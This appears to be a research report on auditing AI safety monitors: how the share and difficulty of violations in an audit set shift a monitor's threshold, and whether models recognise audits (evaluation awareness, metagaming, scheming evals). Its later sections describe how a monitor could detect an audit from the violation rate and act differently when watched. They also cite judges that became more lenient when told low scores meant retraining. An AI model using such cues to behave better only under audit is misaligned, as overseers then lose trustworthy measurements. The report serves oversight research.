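The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

These rates imply that the radiologists' c fell from about 0.16 in the clinic to −0.28 in the laboratory. That shift of 0.44 is far smaller than the shift of nearly 3 that the threshold rule prescribes. Their d′ also appears to have been higher in the laboratory (1.8 against 1.4), but the clinic results come from only 50 cases of each kind, too few to establish a difference.

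The laboratory readers also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because readers should try harder with real patients. But the design can't separate the effect of cancer being common among the cases from the effect of readers knowing they were in a study.

### Rare categories can also widen

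Other experiments found the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, this group began to call some of the in-between dots blue. The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become less common, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent participants.

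The same thing happened in a task closer to a monitor's. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In another dot experiment, the researchers raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and participants called fewer dots blue. A monitor moved from production to an enriched audit would encounter a similar rise in the share of violations.

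Feedback helps explain why the two effects point in opposite directions. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had 51 people judge coloured dots with and without being told after each answer whether it was right. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called fewer dots blue if they received feedback and more dots blue if they didn't. Their d′ hardly changed either way. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are answering "no" and compensate, while people with feedback learn that false alarms make up a growing share of their mistakes and become stricter.

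Without feedback, the widening effect is less dependable. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked medical professionals and novices to pick out abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell abnormal when abnormal cells were rare, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed much. The researchers also describe earlier work in which just telling people that targets were rare made them stricter. This may be why radiologists, who already know that cancer is rare, become strict in the clinic without immediate feedback.

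The two effects would bias an enriched audit in opposite directions.

| Response to rare violations | When people show it | Borderline items in an enriched audit | Audit's estimate of production sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | They know the rate or receive feedback | Flagged more often than in production | Too high |
| Wider category | They receive no feedback and don't know the rate | Flagged less often than in production | Too low |

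Monitors rarely learn after each verdict whether it was right, but training may have given them expectations about base rates. The human evidence therefore doesn't show which way a monitor's verdicts would move.

### Order and batch effects in AI judges

When AI judges read several items together, their earlier verdicts affect later ones. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three models the same 30 research proposals in one context and had them accept or reject each in turn. They repeated this 200 times, shuffling the order each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 8.9).

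Some of that gap could be simple arithmetic. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so once a strong one has appeared, the remaining proposals are slightly weaker on average. If Gemini had given each proposal the same verdict every time, this alone would have produced a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. But Li and Ding also fitted a model that accounts for each proposal's quality:

P(accept) = σ(quality + β × previous verdict + first-item effect + batch effect)

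The previous verdict is coded as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. β was negative for all three judges, so accepting one proposal made the judge less likely to accept the next. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on each of the previous three verdicts, while GPT-5.4-mini's depended on the last one and the one three places back. In new batches, 34 of 36 observed probabilities fell within the fitted models' 95% prediction intervals.

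Strictness also varied from one batch to another, even though every batch contained the same proposals. A proposal that Gemini would accept half the time in an average batch would be accepted 34% of the time in a batch where Gemini was one standard deviation stricter than usual, and 66% of the time in one where it was one standard deviation more lenient. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures are 25% and 75%. An auditor who puts 1,000 items in a single context may therefore get a precise measurement of the monitor's strictness in that context alone. Spreading the items over many contexts averages out this variation.

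The violation rate never changed, so neither effect is a response to it. If the order effect carried over to monitors, each flag would make a monitor less likely to flag the next item. In a balanced audit, about half of all items would follow a flag, while in production almost none would. A six-point effect would therefore make the monitor about three points less likely to flag an item in the audit than a comparable item in production. This shift would be in the same direction as the widening of categories that Levari and colleagues found, and much smaller than the shifts that the threshold rule can produce.

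### Thresholds set by the batch

The mix can also affect verdicts through the software that turns a model's scores into flags. Barrios and Barrios tested a method that labels a scene unsafe if its score is above the average for its batch. The method needs no labelled data, and it can help a model like the one that ranked the two train scenes correctly but called both safe. But it works best when about half of the batch is unsafe.

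The researchers compared the accuracy gained this way with the gain from the best possible single threshold. On the train-scene benchmark, the batch average achieved a median of 66% of that gain when half the scenes were unsafe, but only 31% when one in ten was. On another image benchmark, VSCBench, the figure fell from 18% to −10%, meaning the method made the labels less accurate.

The problem would be far worse in production. For the monitor with d′ = 3, the average score in a batch is 3p. In a balanced audit, this puts the threshold at 1.5, the best possible value, with 93% sensitivity and a 6.7% false positive rate. At a violation rate of 0.1%, the threshold would drop almost to zero, and the monitor would flag nearly every violation but also half of all benign items, even though it would give each item the same score in both settings.

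### Past cases and recorded verdicts

A monitor with memory might consult similar cases it has already judged. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how such cases affect decisions about refunds, warranties and insurance claims. They selected 65 requests that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and showed each one alongside three near-copies presented as past cases.

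In one comparison, the researchers changed the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" and kept the facts the same. In another, they removed the decisions and replaced cases that deserved denial with cases that deserved approval. The table shows by how many percentage points each change raised or lowered the approval rate for the new request.

| Model | Recorded decisions changed to "approve" | Facts changed to favour approval |
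|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not detectable) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not detectable) | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not detectable) | −19.0 |

Recorded decisions pulled new decisions towards them in four of the seven models. The other three, which include the largest Claude and GPT models tested, showed no detectable pull. The facts of past cases had the opposite effect in every model. For example, a guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes seemed to have a weak claim compared with a past guest who had no hot water. Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced their pull from 39 points to 22.

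A monitor that retrieved past cases from an enriched audit would see more severe violations and more recorded flags. The flags could make it more likely to flag a borderline item, while the severe violations could make the same item look mild by comparison. Either effect would probably be weaker in an ordinary stream than in these tests, which showed close decisions beside near-copies. Recorded decisions had much less influence on DeepSeek when the past cases were variants of a different request.

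Earlier scores for the same item can also influence a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told eight models that the text they were rating was a revision and gave them a previous score, chosen at random from below the pass mark. Seven gave lower ratings than they did without this information. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1. In a follow-up test on one model and task, a warning to disregard the information didn't reduce the effect. Auditors should therefore remove earlier verdicts from any items they resubmit.

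### Judges that hold to their priors

Other evidence suggests that AI judges often adjust their verdicts too little when the context changes. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on whether users' requests were safe. When the researchers added explanations of local terms and events to a set of multilingual requests, the judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of them. Irrelevant explanations did not notably reduce the judges' accuracy.

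The judges also often failed to apply new policies. One policy counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. Following these policies required changing more than 15% of verdicts on the multilingual requests, but the judges changed about 5% on average. They changed more than twice as many when the researchers kept the definitions but called the two categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". Most of the judges therefore seem to have understood the new rules but still applied what they had learned about safety in training.

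A monitor with such fixed views might judge obvious violations the same way whatever surrounds them. This is compatible with the large effects Yao and colleagues found, because they deliberately chose close decisions. Context may change borderline verdicts but not clear ones, in which case it would especially affect an audit full of borderline items. But none of these experiments varied the violation rate in a model's context while keeping the test items fixed, so they can't show how much the mix alone would change a monitor's sensitivity.

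### Separating a threshold shift from test recognition

Suppose an audit measures 93% sensitivity and a later investigation finds only 21% in production. A monitor with d′ = 3 that followed the threshold rule would produce this gap even if it had no notion of a test, and so might a monitor whose audit contained easier violations. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the monitor recognised the audit and behaved better.

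Calculating d′ and c for both settings helps only partly. If d′ is the same and c differs, the monitor has changed its threshold but not its ability to tell items apart. But it could have done so because it recognised the audit and decided to flag more readily. A higher d′ in the audit could mean that the monitor was taking more care or that the audit's items were easier to tell apart.

An auditor can separate the two explanations by placing the same test items in four settings that vary the mix and the signs of a test independently. The sensitivities below are invented.

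| | Production mix | Half violations |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of a test | 70% | 88% |
| Clear signs of a test | 74% | 92% |

A simple comparison of production with an audit would show a 22-point gap, from 70% to 92%. The other two settings show that the mix accounts for 18 of those points and the signs of a test account for the other four.

A stream that is half violations but shows no sign of a test is the hardest setting to create, because the mix is itself a cue. The auditor can give the monitor an ordinary reason for the mix, such as a role reviewing items that another classifier has already flagged. Evans and colleagues suggest something similar for radiologists, with known cases inserted among patients called back for further examination, where cancer really is more common. If the monitor still catches more violations in such a stream, it is more likely because it expects more of them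 than because it suspects a test.

This experiment is easier to run on an AI monitor than on people. Evans and colleagues couldn't ask radiologists to read thousands of healthy mammograms in a laboratory, but a monitor can read a long series of benign items and start each setting with no memory of the others. An auditor needs about 200 violations per setting to detect a difference between 80% and 90% sensitivity with 80% statistical power, or fewer if the analysis compares verdicts on the same item across settings. The auditor also needs to repeat each setting unchanged, because a monitor's verdicts can vary between identical runs.

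An easier check is to have the monitor judge every audit item twice, once alone in a fresh context and once among the other audit items. If its error rates differ by more than they do between identical runs, the surrounding items are affecting its verdicts. If they don't, the mix probably isn't causing a gap between audit and production, and the auditor should look for causes in the items themselves, including cues in individual items.

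## Have current models been shown to recognise audits from these cues?

Current models have not yet been shown to recognise audits from the rate of violations or the difficulty of items. They are very good at recognising many kinds of test, but the evidence suggests they do so mainly from format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the experiments studied models that answer questions or carry out tasks, not monitors. No published experiment appears to have changed only the mix of items and measured whether a monitor then suspected an audit.

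### Tests that GPT-5.2 could identify

Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2 transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations and traditional tests. To replay a conversation, they kept the real messages and had the model write only the last reply again. GPT-5.2 then read each transcript in a fresh context and classified it as real traffic or a test.

The researchers also searched the first model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee its work.

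| Transcripts | Number | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 224,000 | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting loopholes) | 1,000 | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 3,000 | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
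| AIME (competition mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 360 | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private programming tasks) | 809 | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms on real traffic involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

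Violations can't explain these results. The detector identified almost every AIME transcript as a test, although AIME problems contain nothing a safety policy would forbid. It also read one transcript per call, so it couldn't have detected an unusual share of violations. The replayed conversations don't isolate the effect of the violation rate either, because they kept roughly the violation rate of real traffic as well as its format.

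To recognise an audit, a monitor would have to infer that someone was checking its own verdicts. The detector instead inferred that someone was testing another model, and a monitor could correctly conclude the same about a transcript without suspecting an audit.

### What models notice without being asked

GPT-5.2 recognised far more tests when asked than it mentioned in its own reasoning. The detector identified 99.99% of the scheming transcripts as tests, but the model that produced them mentioned an alignment test in only 26.8%. Most of those mentions came from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 43.7%, and eight of the 15 scheming tests had no mentions. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted mentions as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and identification on request as closer to an upper bound.

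There is some evidence that a test's content can reveal it. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when asked to rate Apollo Research's scenarios about disabling oversight, put the probability of a test at 0.9 to 0.98, compared with mostly 0.1 to 0.35 for the researchers' own real prompts. Claude's reasoning mentioned contradictory instructions in 97% of cases, threats in 89% and an artificial ethical dilemma in 37%. In a reply to a comment, the author made the stronger claim that Claude mentioned a moral dilemma "essentially always".

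Difficulty might reveal an audit in a similar way, because items close to the decision boundary are useful for testing a monitor, just as moral dilemmas are useful for testing an agent. One commenter on the post reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly traced a borderline item, "How do I stab a balloon to pop it?", to XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous. But the model may have seen that question during training, in which case it recognised the benchmark rather than the difficulty.

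The question may also have prompted these answers. One commenter suggests that Claude's stated reasons could be justifications after the fact. The commenter who described the balloon example reports that models sometimes cite the question as a reason to suspect a test.

A model's unprompted reasoning can be hard to interpret too. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes models that used "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably, or switched between the two explanations. During part of the training of o3, an earlier reasoning model, mentions of alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment tests, although that stage included no alignment tasks. Metagaming on a test about falsifying logs later fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by release. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing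 it down.

### Separating format from purpose

If models rely on format, they should recognise tests less well when format no longer predicts purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in open models. On a standard collection of real and test conversations, the best of 37 models reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then varied format and purpose independently across 5,733 prompts, so that some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat.

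On these prompts, the best AUC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.644 to 0.491, both about chance. Both models classified benchmark-style prompts as tests, whatever the prompts' purpose.

Nayan and colleagues also found that different measures of evaluation awareness rarely agreed. Of 15 correlations between them, only one was significant, between how well models detected tests and how they responded to safety-related framing. When 35 models learned that a grader would assess their response, their average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. But when they learned that the situation was real, it fell further, to 12.2%. More cautious behaviour after a mention of grading therefore doesn't show that a model behaves better in tests than in real use.

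A model may also detect that it is being tested without writing about it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six open models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts, one describing the model's conversation partner as a real user and the other as an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe separated real conversations from test questions with an AUC above 0.7. The conversations and test questions also differ in format, so the probe may have detected format as well as purpose.

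At least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which ones would. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was weaker than the best result from a random direction in the activations. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen3-8B and two Olmo 3 models towards the evaluation side, mentions of testing increased, so the internal signal can influence what a model writes about tests. If a monitor's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is therefore only weak evidence that the monitor doesn't suspect one.

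### What changes when tests become more realistic

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog notes that a model's answer about whether a transcript is realistic is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how well calibrated such answers are. Anthropic's researchers instead show a model a test transcript beside a real one and ask which is more realistic. If the model can't tell them apart, it picks the test transcript half the time.

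Ahlqvist and colleagues applied this measure to simulated conversations that test a model's alignment. Before each turn, the model running the test drafted four possible moves. A copy of the target model criticised each draft and, after two rounds of revision, chose the most realistic. This method raised the test transcripts' win rate against real conversations for all four targets, but the rate did not come close to 50% for any of them.

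| Target model | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The revised tests were also less overt, more gradual and longer. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the harm was stated openly in the original tests, but it went along with those embedded in routine work in the revised ones. That could be because it no longer suspected a test or because the harm was harder to notice. An auditor who makes violations more realistic faces the same ambiguity, since the change may also alter how difficult they are to detect.

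Tests built from real material can be much harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues simulated the results of a programming agent's commands, using the original session, the codebase as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. When a GPT-5.4 model compared simulated sessions with real ones, it chose the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these resources. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, set their tests in Google's own codebases and found little evaluation awareness, which usually came from prompts that encouraged the model to act independently, not from the setting.

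These methods remove many of the cues that models currently use. If auditors of monitors also remove them, an unusual proportion of violations or hard cases could become the most informative cue left.

### Judges that knew what their verdicts would do

Gupta and colleagues studied judges directly, but they tested the effect of stated consequences, not the ability to recognise an audit. Three open models judged the same 1,520 responses, made up of safe answers, subtly harmful or flawed answers, refusals and blatant violations, under a neutral prompt and three others. In two of those three, the judge read that low scores would lead to the judged model's retraining or decommissioning. In the third, it read that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users.

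Judges usually became more lenient. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the share of subtly harmful responses they flagged fell by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points. The largest fall was DeepSeek-R1-32B's, from 33.1% to 23.3%, when the prompt said that high scores would lead to wider release. The researchers had expected that prompt to make judges stricter.

The effect was weaker on the other safety benchmark, WildGuard, where Qwen2.5-72B flagged slightly more of the subtly harmful responses under two of the three prompts. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two benchmarks, depending on the judge and prompt. Their detailed results show a smaller effect, averaging about 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard.

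At least part of the change looks like a threshold shift. When Qwen was told that low scores would lead to retraining, its flags on subtly harmful HarmBench responses fell from 38.7% to 32.7%, and its flags on safe ones fell from 10.0% to 7.3%. These rates imply that its criterion, c, rose from 0.78 to 0.95 while its sensitivity, d′, stayed at about 1.0.

The prompts stated the consequences, so the judges didn't have to infer them from the items. One prompt called the exercise "a critical safety audit", but this referred to an audit of the model being judged. Nothing suggested that anyone was checking the judges' own verdicts.

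The evidence that the influence went unmentioned is also narrow. Only DeepSeek-R1 produced reasoning that the researchers could inspect, and they searched it for keywords. They found no matches in 4,560 judgments, although their list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". It is surprising that reasoning about harmful content contained none of these words, so the search itself needs checking. *The Silent Judge* (2025) offers some independent evidence that judges leave such influences unmentioned. The judges it tested favoured responses labelled as coming from 2025 over those labelled 1950, but never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

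### How people recognise test items

Forensic laboratories have recorded how often people recognise tests hidden in their ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes mock cases that staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center submitted as if they came from the police. By 2018, the laboratory aimed to make these about 5% of its casework. Analysts completed 901 mock cases between September 2015 and December 2018 and recognised 51. These counts exclude 40 firearms cases in which examiners knew about the check.

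| Type of work | Mock cases completed | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3.4%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (10.9%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 (8.8%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12.0%) |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 |

Some analysts noticed flaws in a single case, such as handwriting on a form that was too neat for a police officer's, a gun from the laboratory's own collection, or a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. Others compared cases and noticed that several blood kits had consecutive case numbers, or that drug samples given to two analysts who worked near each other produced almost identical results. A monitor that sees one item at a time could use only the first kind of cue.

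The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for each mock case they recognised and fined them $1 for a wrong guess. Hundl and colleagues don't report how many guesses were wrong, so the recognition rates don't show how often the analysts' suspicions were right. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun.

Some of the clues concerned quality, such as bullets or cartridge cases that looked "too clean" and fingerprints that were "too good". Unusual difficulty was not among the clues the researchers describe, even though the laboratory made some of its tests difficult on purpose. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that about half of the comparisons in the laboratory's mock firearms cases involved two guns of the same class, whose marks are harder to tell apart. Examiners reached no firm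 conclusion in 40.3% of comparisons, and the researchers warn that this rate may not represent ordinary casework. Analysts regularly handle damaged or ambiguous evidence, so a difficult case may not have seemed out of place.

Knowing about a test can also affect accuracy. Hundl and colleagues cite a national study from 1977 in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared tests. If monitors behaved the same way, an audit they recognised would understate their production error rates.

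Companies that pay online workers to label data face a similar problem when they mix in questions with known answers to check accuracy. Workers can learn to spot these questions if they see the same one repeatedly or share what they've seen with others. They may also notice unusually clear-cut questions, which companies favour because nobody can dispute the correct answer.

### An experiment that would isolate the mix

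The closest study is *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), which varies the share of harmful sentences in a long prompt. As that share rose, models found a larger proportion of the harmful sentences. They also tended to label more sentences harmful when they judged each one separately. The threshold rule predicts the first result, but detection rates alone can't show whether a model suspected a test. The same limitation applies to *AMEL* (2026), which finds that the mix of earlier judgments in a conversation shifts later verdicts, most of all on ambiguous items.

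Other researchers have studied low violation rates only by calculation. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), like *PreAct-Bench*, uses Bayes' rule to recalculate a judge's precision at lower rates but doesn't change what the judge sees.

An experiment to fill this gap would keep a set of target items fixed and vary only the items around them. The targets could include 160 each of blatant violations, borderline violations, clearly benign items and borderline benign items. All items should be formatted like production traffic, so that the format can't reveal the test.

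In the batch condition, the monitor reads 200 other items and then judges one target. Of those 200, violations make up 0%, 5% or 50%, and borderline cases make up 10% or 50%. The researcher applies the borderline share separately to violations and benign items, so that changing one factor doesn't change the other. This gives six combinations, and every target appears in all of them. The 0% setting is the closest to production, because at a violation rate of one in 10,000, about 98% of runs of 200 items contain no violations. The 200 items should be shown without verdicts, since earlier verdicts can influence later ones whatever the mix.

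In the single-call condition, the monitor judges each target alone, so other items can't affect its verdict. Repeated calls show how much its verdicts vary without that influence, and whether a blatant or borderline item is enough by itself to raise suspicion. In further single calls, the instructions could give a violation rate of either one in 10,000 or one in two, without mentioning a test. Any difference in verdicts would then come from the monitor's expectations, not from other items in its context.

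The researcher should measure verdicts and suspicion in separate copies of each run, because asking the monitor about a test could change its verdict. In one copy the monitor judges the target, and in the other it estimates the probability that the stream is a test.

Asking a monitor whether it is being audited will raise its suspicion in every setting, but comparing odds can largely remove this effect if the question has the same influence each time. Suppose the monitor puts the chance of an audit at 50% when there are no violations and at 90% when half the items are violations, a ninefold rise in the odds. If a monitor that hadn't been asked started with odds of 1 to 1,000, the same evidence would raise its estimate to only about 0.9%.

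Stated probabilities may not change so smoothly. A commenter on the LessWrong post found that those from recent Claude models tended to jump between about 0.1–0.3 and 0.7–0.9 as scenarios became less realistic. The experiment should therefore also include a task where the monitor chooses between a test stream and a real one, and a count of unprompted mentions of testing in the verdict runs.

Comparing verdicts on the same targets reduces the number of targets needed. If moving from one mix to another adds a flag to 15% of borderline violations and removes one from 5%, about 155 borderline violations would be enough to detect the change with 80% power. Repeating each setting with different surrounding items would average out differences between batches. Monitors may respond in opposite directions, so researchers should also report each monitor's results separately, as *The Judge is Part of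 the Experiment* recommends for AI judges.

| Effect of the mix on suspicion | Effect on verdicts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The monitor ignores these differences in the mix |
| None | Verdicts change | Its threshold shifts without recognition |
| Suspicion changes | None | It suspects an audit but judges the items the same way |
| Suspicion changes | Verdicts change | Recognition, a threshold shift or both |

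The last result would need a follow-up, because the mix could affect suspicion and verdicts independently. The researcher could give the monitor an ordinary reason for the high violation rate and see whether its verdicts still change when it no longer suspects an audit.

The researcher should also check a finding of no effect by adding a condition in which they tell the monitor outright that it is being audited. If the monitor's reported suspicion doesn't rise even then, the measure is too insensitive to show that the mix has no effect.

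## How can a constructed audit set be rebalanced without losing statistical power?

An auditor can make violations much rarer in an audit set by adding benign items. This doesn't reduce the precision of the sensitivity estimate, which depends on the number of violations in the set, not their share. The extra items cost money to run but need few labels. Difficulty is more awkward to rebalance, since most of the auditor's items may be hard. Adding benign items also doesn't disguise a violation that the monitor already associates with tests.

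### Precision depends on the number of violations

If a monitor's sensitivity is s and the set contains m violations, the 95% interval for the estimate is approximately

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / m)

With 300 violations and 80% sensitivity, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is ±4.5 percentage points. The interval doesn't depend on the number of benign items, so it is the same in a set of 600 items as in a set of 300,000.

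The formula assumes that the violations are independent of one another. Auditors often write one violation and generate variants of it, and a monitor that misses one variant will probably miss others. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, allows for such clusters with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the number of items needed:

design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × correlation within clusters

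Suppose the 300 violations are ten variants each of 30 originals, with a correlation of 0.2 between variants of the same original. The design effect is 2.8, so the set gives only as much precision as about 107 independent violations, and the interval widens to ±7.6 points. Clustering can have a much larger effect. In one comparison of two models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 exam questions, Kotawala's estimate of the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621 after accounting for the questions' grouping into 14 subjects.

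An auditor who changes the mix also relies on the monitor making errors at the same rates in both settings. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how much can depend on this. They use a judge's measured error rates to correct its verdicts on new data, much as an auditor might estimate the true violation rate in production:

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

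where f is the false positive rate. In simulations, the correction stayed unbiased when the labelled data and the new data had different proportions of correct answers, while three other methods that used labelled data became biased. But the simulated judge had fixed error rates. Lee and colleagues consider this realistic because people usually give the judge the same prompt in both settings.

Keeping the prompt the same isn't enough if the surrounding items shift the monitor's threshold. The earlier monitor with d′ = 3, which follows the threshold rule, flags 93% of violations and 6.7% of benign items in a balanced audit. In production with a violation rate of 0.1%, it would flag only 0.028% of all items. Putting these figures into the formula gives an estimated violation rate of about −7.7%, which is impossible, and more labels from the same balanced audit wouldn't fix the error.

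The best mix of labels also depends on the purpose of the audit. An auditor needs labelled violations to estimate sensitivity, but mostly needs labelled benign items to estimate how common violations are in production, because a small error in the false positive rate can exceed a low violation rate. For a monitor with 83% sensitivity, a 0.4% false positive rate and one violation per 10,000 items, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use implies about 1,700 benign labels for every labelled violation.

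### The price of dilution

Dilution means adding benign items until violations are rare. The dilution costs in the table are based on an illustrative price of $0.002 per call, roughly what a monitor would cost if it read 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per item at $1 per million tokens.

| Violations as a share of the set | Violations | Benign items | Cost of running the monitor | 95% interval for sensitivity |
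|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 300 | $1 | ±4.5 points |
| 1% | 300 | 29,700 | $60 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.1% | 300 | 299,700 | $600 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.01% | 300 | 2,999,700 | $6,000 | ±4.5 points |

A monitor that reads long agent sessions would cost more to test. At 50,000 tokens per call, running it on the 299,700 benign items in the third row would cost about $15,000, and the auditor would pay that again for each new version of the monitor.

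Labelling those items by hand, at a minute each, would take almost two and a half years of full-time work. The auditor can avoid nearly all of this work by drawing the filler from production and treating it as benign. At one violation per 10,000 items, the filler will contain about 30 unlabelled violations. These don't affect the sensitivity estimate, which uses only the 300 known violations.

The 30 violations do affect the measured false positive rate. If the monitor catches 24 of them, the auditor will count those correct flags as false alarms. This hardly matters for a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.4%, which will also raise about 1,200 real false alarms. But for a monitor with a rate of 0.004%, which raises only 12, the 24 extra flags would triple the measured rate.

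The auditor can correct this by labelling only the filler items that the monitor flags. In the 0.4% case there are about 1,220 of them, which would take about 20 hours to label. The auditor should leave the 24 violations found this way out of the sensitivity calculation. The six that the monitor missed are still unlabelled, so including only the ones it caught would raise the estimate from 80% to 81.5%.

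The larger set also gives a much more precise estimate of the false positive rate. With 300 benign items and a true rate of 0.4%, the auditor would expect about one false alarm, too few to estimate the rate well. With 299,700 benign items, the confidence interval is about ±0.02 percentage points.

Many auditors need far less filler than the table suggests. If a monitor reads 50 items per call and keeps no memory between calls, its verdict on a violation can depend only on the other 49 items in the batch. The auditor can therefore build 300 batches, each with one violation and 49 benign items, and leave out the thousands of batches that would contain only benign items. This takes 14,700 benign items and costs about $30. Each violation's surroundings are still realistic, because at a production rate of one violation per 10,000 items, a violation shares its batch with another only about 0.5%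 of the time. If the monitor judges one item per call, filler does not improve the sensitivity estimate. The auditor needs the full 299,700 benign items only if the monitor has memory across calls.

### What dilution leaves exposed

Even the full amount may not be enough for a monitor with a long memory. Counting the 30 unlabelled violations, the diluted set has a violation rate of 0.11%, 11 times the production rate in this example. By the formula for Wald's test, a monitor that recognised every violation and knew both rates would need about 2,700 items on average, less than 1% of the set, to identify the audit. Adding more production filler brings the rate closer to normal but can never match it, because the filler contains violations at the normal rate.

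Dilution also does not weaken the cue that a single violation gives the monitor that it is being audited. The strength of that cue depends on the ratio of audit violations to natural ones. The auditor has to spread the audit through live traffic to weaken it.

The 10% limit on suspicion requires nine natural violations for every audit violation. An audit with 300 violations therefore needs 2,700 natural ones, which takes 27 million production items. The monitor would have judged those items anyway, so the audit adds only 300 calls, but it cannot finish until production has supplied that many items.

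| Production items per day | Time to place 300 audit violations |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 27 days |
| 100,000 | 9 months |
| 10,000 | 7.4 years |

The monitor may change before a long audit finishes. If an operator with 100,000 items a day replaces its monitor every three months, the auditor can place only about 100 violations with each version, which gives an interval of ±7.8 points. Pooling the versions would narrow the interval but could hide a decline in the newest one. An auditor who accepts even odds that a recognised violation is a test can finish with three million items instead of 27 million.

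A monitor with memory could still detect 300 extra violations on top of 2,700, unless the natural rate varies enough from week to week to hide an 11% increase.

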